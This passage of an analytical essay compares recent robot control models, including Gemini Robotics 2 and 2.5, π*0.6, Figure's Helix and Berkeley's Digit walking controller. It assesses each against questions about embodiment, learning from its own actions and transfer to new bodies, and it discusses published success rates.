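The model does better on the second question. It can choose to turn the robot to get a better view, as GPT-5.1 did, without needing a demonstration, when the plush penguin was no longer on camera.

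Practice changes the model's files but not its weights, so the model has learned from its own actions only if the files count as part of the agent. It can work out roughly how a movement will change its view, but it could already do that before it controlled this robot. Switching to a new body requires little change, except that someone or something has to rewrite the notes. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has also made real robots unscrew bottle caps, solve a Rubik's cube and draw, without special training for some of these tasks.

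### Gemini Robotics 2

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced three models in July. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a reasoning model that plans and talks to people. The other two are VLAs, one of them small enough to run on the robot's own computer. Google DeepMind's earlier models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body. In the new demonstration, Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it a few steps to some shelves and put it in a bin on the bottom shelf.

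The planner can't move anything by itself. It is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as calling VLAs or navigation software as tools and following the robot's progress on video. This adds a slow feedback loop, since the planner can order a step again if the video shows that it failed.

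It is harder to tell how directly the VLA controls the legs. Parada describes control "from feet to fingertips", which could mean that the network sets every joint, or that it sends a walking speed to a separate balance controller. *CLIFT* (2026), from another team, uses the second arrangement to run the on-device model on a Unitree G1. The VLA receives images from two head cameras along with the robot's joint positions and posture. It sets target angles for the arms and hands, but only a speed and a direction to face for the lower body. A controller trained by reinforcement learning turns these outputs into joint commands and keeps the robot standing.

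In that set-up, the VLA plans movement in chunks of 1.6 seconds and receives a new image only after the robot has carried out the whole chunk. A cup knocked off a 90 cm worktop reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds. If it falls early in a chunk, it will have been on the floor for about a second before the VLA receives the next image. The balance controller reacts much faster, but it has no information about the cup.

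Success rates depended heavily on the physical task. For whole-body movement, Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports success rates of 76.3% for picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. Reaching the floor requires the robot to shift more of its weight, which may be why it was hardest, though objects on the floor are also farther from a camera in the head. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports 32% to 92% for tasks with a five-fingered hand and 74.2% to 89.6% for tasks with two-finger grippers. Constantin's (2026) *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* concludes from the company's own figures that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

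Of these systems, the on-device model has the best published evidence on the fifth question. Parada says it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) shows how the model's success rate rose as the team collected more hours of data for each task on two robots that were not in its earlier training.

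| New robot | Model | With the least data | With the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101, a cheap arm popular with hobbyists | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| SO101 | Its predecessor | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |
| Dexmate | Its predecessor | 13.3% | 33.3% |

If a body were like a keyboard, the model's starting rate should have been much higher. It needed data from the new robot before it could use what it had learned on others. But its advantage over its predecessor grew with more data, so the newer model was better prepared to learn a new body, as VLAct was in the experiment with the GR-1 humanoid. Some of the tasks may also have been new, which could explain part of the low starting rate. A supporter of the interface view could also say that a few hours is not long to install a new device.

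### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind released the next version of the large VLA on 10 November 2026 and tested it on more than 200 tasks. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a 30% improvement raises a 50% success rate to 65%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists much larger gains on some individual tasks.

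| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a pastry with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Most of these tasks involve sustained contact or soft material, which general models have struggled with. The progress is large, although the 40% result for trousers is hard to reconcile with the "human-level dexterity" that Parada's company advertises on its product page for 2.5. We can infer little from this progress about the body's share of the control. If the robots had the same hands in both tests, the improvement came from better training or a better network, and the hands' contribution did not change.

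In the trial with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, Apollo 2 worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets out of a bulk bin in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. The success rate was 96%.

凤凰网 points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, and 易 adds that nobody has said how often a person took over. The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If a robot succeeds in 24 of 25 attempts, or 96%, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be roughly 95% to 97%. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, a robot would place ten in a row without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

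Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and performed almost as well when it moved to the real line. The move changed the surroundings but not the type of robot, so it doesn't answer the fifth question. The weeks of training suggest that a general VLA still has to be fitted to a particular job and body before a factory can use it.

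The answer to the third question may be changing. According to 智东西, Google DeepMind now uses its general model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice runs in them, which it combines with real demonstrations. Argon also watches videos of failed attempts and proposes causes, which the researchers test in simulation or on the robot. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the VLA trains on the results of its own attempts in those simulations or only gets more demonstrations to imitate. If it trains on its own attempts, it is learning from what it does; otherwise, like the carried kitten in Held and Hein's experiment, it is still learning from movements it did not control.

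There is also little evidence on the fourth question. The new version adjusts its movements during a task to avoid hazards, which raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. To keep its elbow away from a person, the system needs information about the elbow's position. But engineers may have supplied the arm's geometry, as Wang and colleagues did with EmbodiSteer, and a supplied geometry isn't a learned model of the body.

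### π\*0.6

Among the VLAs here, the third question has the clearest answer for Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 (November 2025), because it trained on its own attempts at making espresso and folding laundry. The robot used for most of this work has two fixed six-joint arms with two-finger grippers, a camera on each wrist and a third camera that views the whole scene. The model combines a VLM of about 4 billion parameters with an action expert of fewer than 1 billion, and it outputs joint positions in chunks, at 50 positions per second.

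Hoffmann and Patni would rate the body poorly. Because the model commands positions, the arms behave much like Zahedi and Ay's gripper, which simply follows commands. The wrist cameras move with the hands, but no published test shows the policy moving a hand just to get a better look. Practice could in principle teach it to do so, since the training favours movements that save time, and looking closely at a crumpled shirt first may shorten the attempt.

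π\*0.6 probably doesn't have a model of its body in the sense that Butlin, Long and colleagues require. The second network, which estimates how long the rest of an attempt will take, has learned what progress looks like, but this knowledge is more about laundry and coffee machines than about the robot's arms. The VLA doesn't receive a record of its earlier commands, so if a sleeve moves, it can't compare the movement with the command it just sent to the gripper.

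The model's practice may still have tied it closely to this pair of arms. A VLA that has learned how fast it can fling a towel with one set of motors might fling it badly with another. To find out, the company would have to run the trained model on different arms and compare it with a copy that had practised on those arms.

### Helix and GR00T 2

Figure announced Helix, a model that controls the upper body of its humanoid, in February 2025. A VLM with 7 billion parameters processes the scene seven to nine times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters moves the arms, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together on about 500 hours of teleoperated movement, using errors in movement to update both. Learning to move this robot therefore had some lasting effect on the VLM, which would not happen with a frozen planner, but Figure has not published a test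 of what that effect is.

Helix 02, announced in January 2026, extends control to the legs and adds a third network that keeps the robot balanced. This network has only about 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second. It learned from more than 1,000 hours of human movement data and from practice in simulation. The middle network now also receives images from palm cameras and readings from fingertip touch sensors, so it can respond when a cup starts to slip behind the robot's fingers, out of a head camera's view.

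Helix's head movements are the most interesting for the second question. Figure reported that the first Helix followed its hands with its head as it worked, which changed what it could see and reach. This resembles the behavior of the humanoid that tracked an orange ball, which made its images more predictable. But human operators recorded the training movements, and people look at their hands when they work. Helix may be moving its head to see, or it may be copying the operators. Fixing the head in place would show whether the changing view matters to its success. Hiding an object in an unusual place would show whether Helix can search for it, provided no operator had to search during training.

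The balance network more plausibly learned through its own body than the rest of the system did, because its training used the results of movements it tried in a simulated copy of the robot. Figure has not reported what happens when any part of Helix is run on another company's humanoid.

Nvidia's GR00T 2 divides the work as Gemini Robotics does. 易 reports that in the system Nvidia demonstrated, a general reasoning model breaks the task into steps and checks progress, while GR00T 2 controls the movement. A separate planner is easier to replace than the VLM built into GR00T N1, and replacing it would leave intact everything GR00T 2 had learned from the robot's body.

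### A walking controller that knows one body

In 2024 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Berkeley described a contrasting case, a controller that uses no language or pictures. It runs Digit, a humanoid whose lower legs contain leaf springs. The controller is a small transformer that learned to walk by trial and error in simulation, where the ground and the robot's properties were varied. It then walked outdoors on the real robot without further training. Its inputs are the robot's joint readings, orientation and speed, the requested walking speed, and its own previous commands, all from the last 16 steps, or about a third of a second.

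Digit's springs store and return energy whatever the network does, so the body almost certainly contributes to control, although nobody has measured how much. The network learned only from the results of its own actions. It has no camera, so it never moves in order to see.

Digit's network is also the best candidate for having learned a model of the robot's body. It has a record of its commands and their results, so it can detect when a leg did not go where it should have. When Digit caught a foot on a step, it lifted its legs higher and faster to clear it, though its training had included no steps. Nobody has shown that the network predicts the results of its commands, and it might have learned a set of reactions that work without predictions.

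Digit's controller outputs a list of positions for the robot's joints, so it can't run a robot with different joints. That limit by itself reflects only the format of the commands. A fairer test would change the stiffness of Digit's springs. The controller would probably still work after a small change, because it trained with variations in the body, but fail after a large one.

### Where the views disagree about the same robot

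| System | 1. Body does part of the control | 2. Moves to perceive | 3. Learned from its own actions | 4. Learned model of its body | 5. Loses skill in a new body | 6. Upkeep depends on its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a humanoid | Little | Yes | Only in its notes | Partly, and not from this body | Little | No |
| Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 | Not tested | Not shown | Perhaps, in simulation | Unknown | Yes, in the on-device version | No |
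| π\*0.6 | Little | Not shown | Yes | Doubtful | Not tested | No |
| Helix 02 | Not tested | Possibly | The balance network did | Possibly, for balance | Not tested | No |
| Digit's walking controller | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Yes, for a large change | No |

The systems in the first and last rows are nearly opposites, and people would disagree about which ranks higher. For a roboticist in Brooks's tradition, the Digit controller is the only system here whose body clearly contributes to its behavior, and a language model that sends a humanoid instructions every few seconds is close to the worst case. A supporter of the interface view would call the language model the intelligent one, because it can read a request, look for a cup and then do the same with a different robot, and would call the Digit controller a good reflex. Both sides can accept every entry in the table, because their disagreement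 is about whether walking over a step without falling is a cognitive achievement.

π\*0.6 divides people who are otherwise allies. Those who want robots to learn as babies do should be pleased that it improves through its own attempts, even if they dislike how much it took from the web first. Hoffmann and Patni recommended this kind of practice too, but they would still mark the robot down for its stiff arms and two-finger grippers.

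Supporters of the representational view would want to examine the networks' internals before judging Gemini Robotics or Helix. For them, the fact that a policy receives joint readings isn't enough evidence, since it can use them merely to replay a memorised movement.

All four views agree on the last column. A humanoid that walks to its charger is looking after itself in a sense, but a flat battery would do it no lasting harm. Enactivists conclude that none of these robots has a mind of its own to be shaped, while the other three views take the column to describe only batteries and motors. All four would also agree that no particular body has formed ER 2, the Gemini planner, because it outputs text and works with whatever robots and navigation software a developer connects to it.

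### Which of Hoffmann and Patni's verdicts still hold

Hoffmann and Patni based their 2025 verdicts on systems from 2022 to 2024, and two of those verdicts are now out of date. They objected that robots ran on a single loop at 3 to 10 cycles a second, but Helix 02 runs three networks at different speeds, the fastest at 1,000 cycles a second. Slow loops are still in use, though, and the VLA in *CLIFT* processes images of the scene less than once a second. They also objected that robots learned only from recordings of people's choices, but π\*0.6 is a clear exception.

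The complaint about two-finger grippers is partly out of date. Apollo 2 has a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, which it uses to tie knots and seal plastic bags. But the main complaint was that the body did too little, and more joints don't fix that. If the model has to specify every joint angle, a hand with more joints gives it more work, whereas the Yokoi hand needs only one command.

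Robot models are starting to receive touch data. Helix 02 gets it from sensors in the robot's fingertips, but Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 still receives only text, images and the robot's own joint readings. The web still doesn't supply useful touch data, so Figure had to collect or simulate any that Helix learned from.

The other verdicts still hold. The robots with vision use ordinary colour cameras rather than visual sensors designed for a task. There is little published evidence that any of them moves in order to perceive, except for the language models, which can decide to look around. Hoffmann and Patni's "gigantic brain" has not shrunk either. In the first Helix, the part that interprets the scene has almost 90 times as many parameters as the part that moves the body. Google DeepMind and Nvidia now put a separate general model on top of the VLA, which increases the imbalance. Whether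 that is a fault depends on how much the robot has to understand. Sorting brackets in Kecskemét, for example, might need a smaller model and a better hand.
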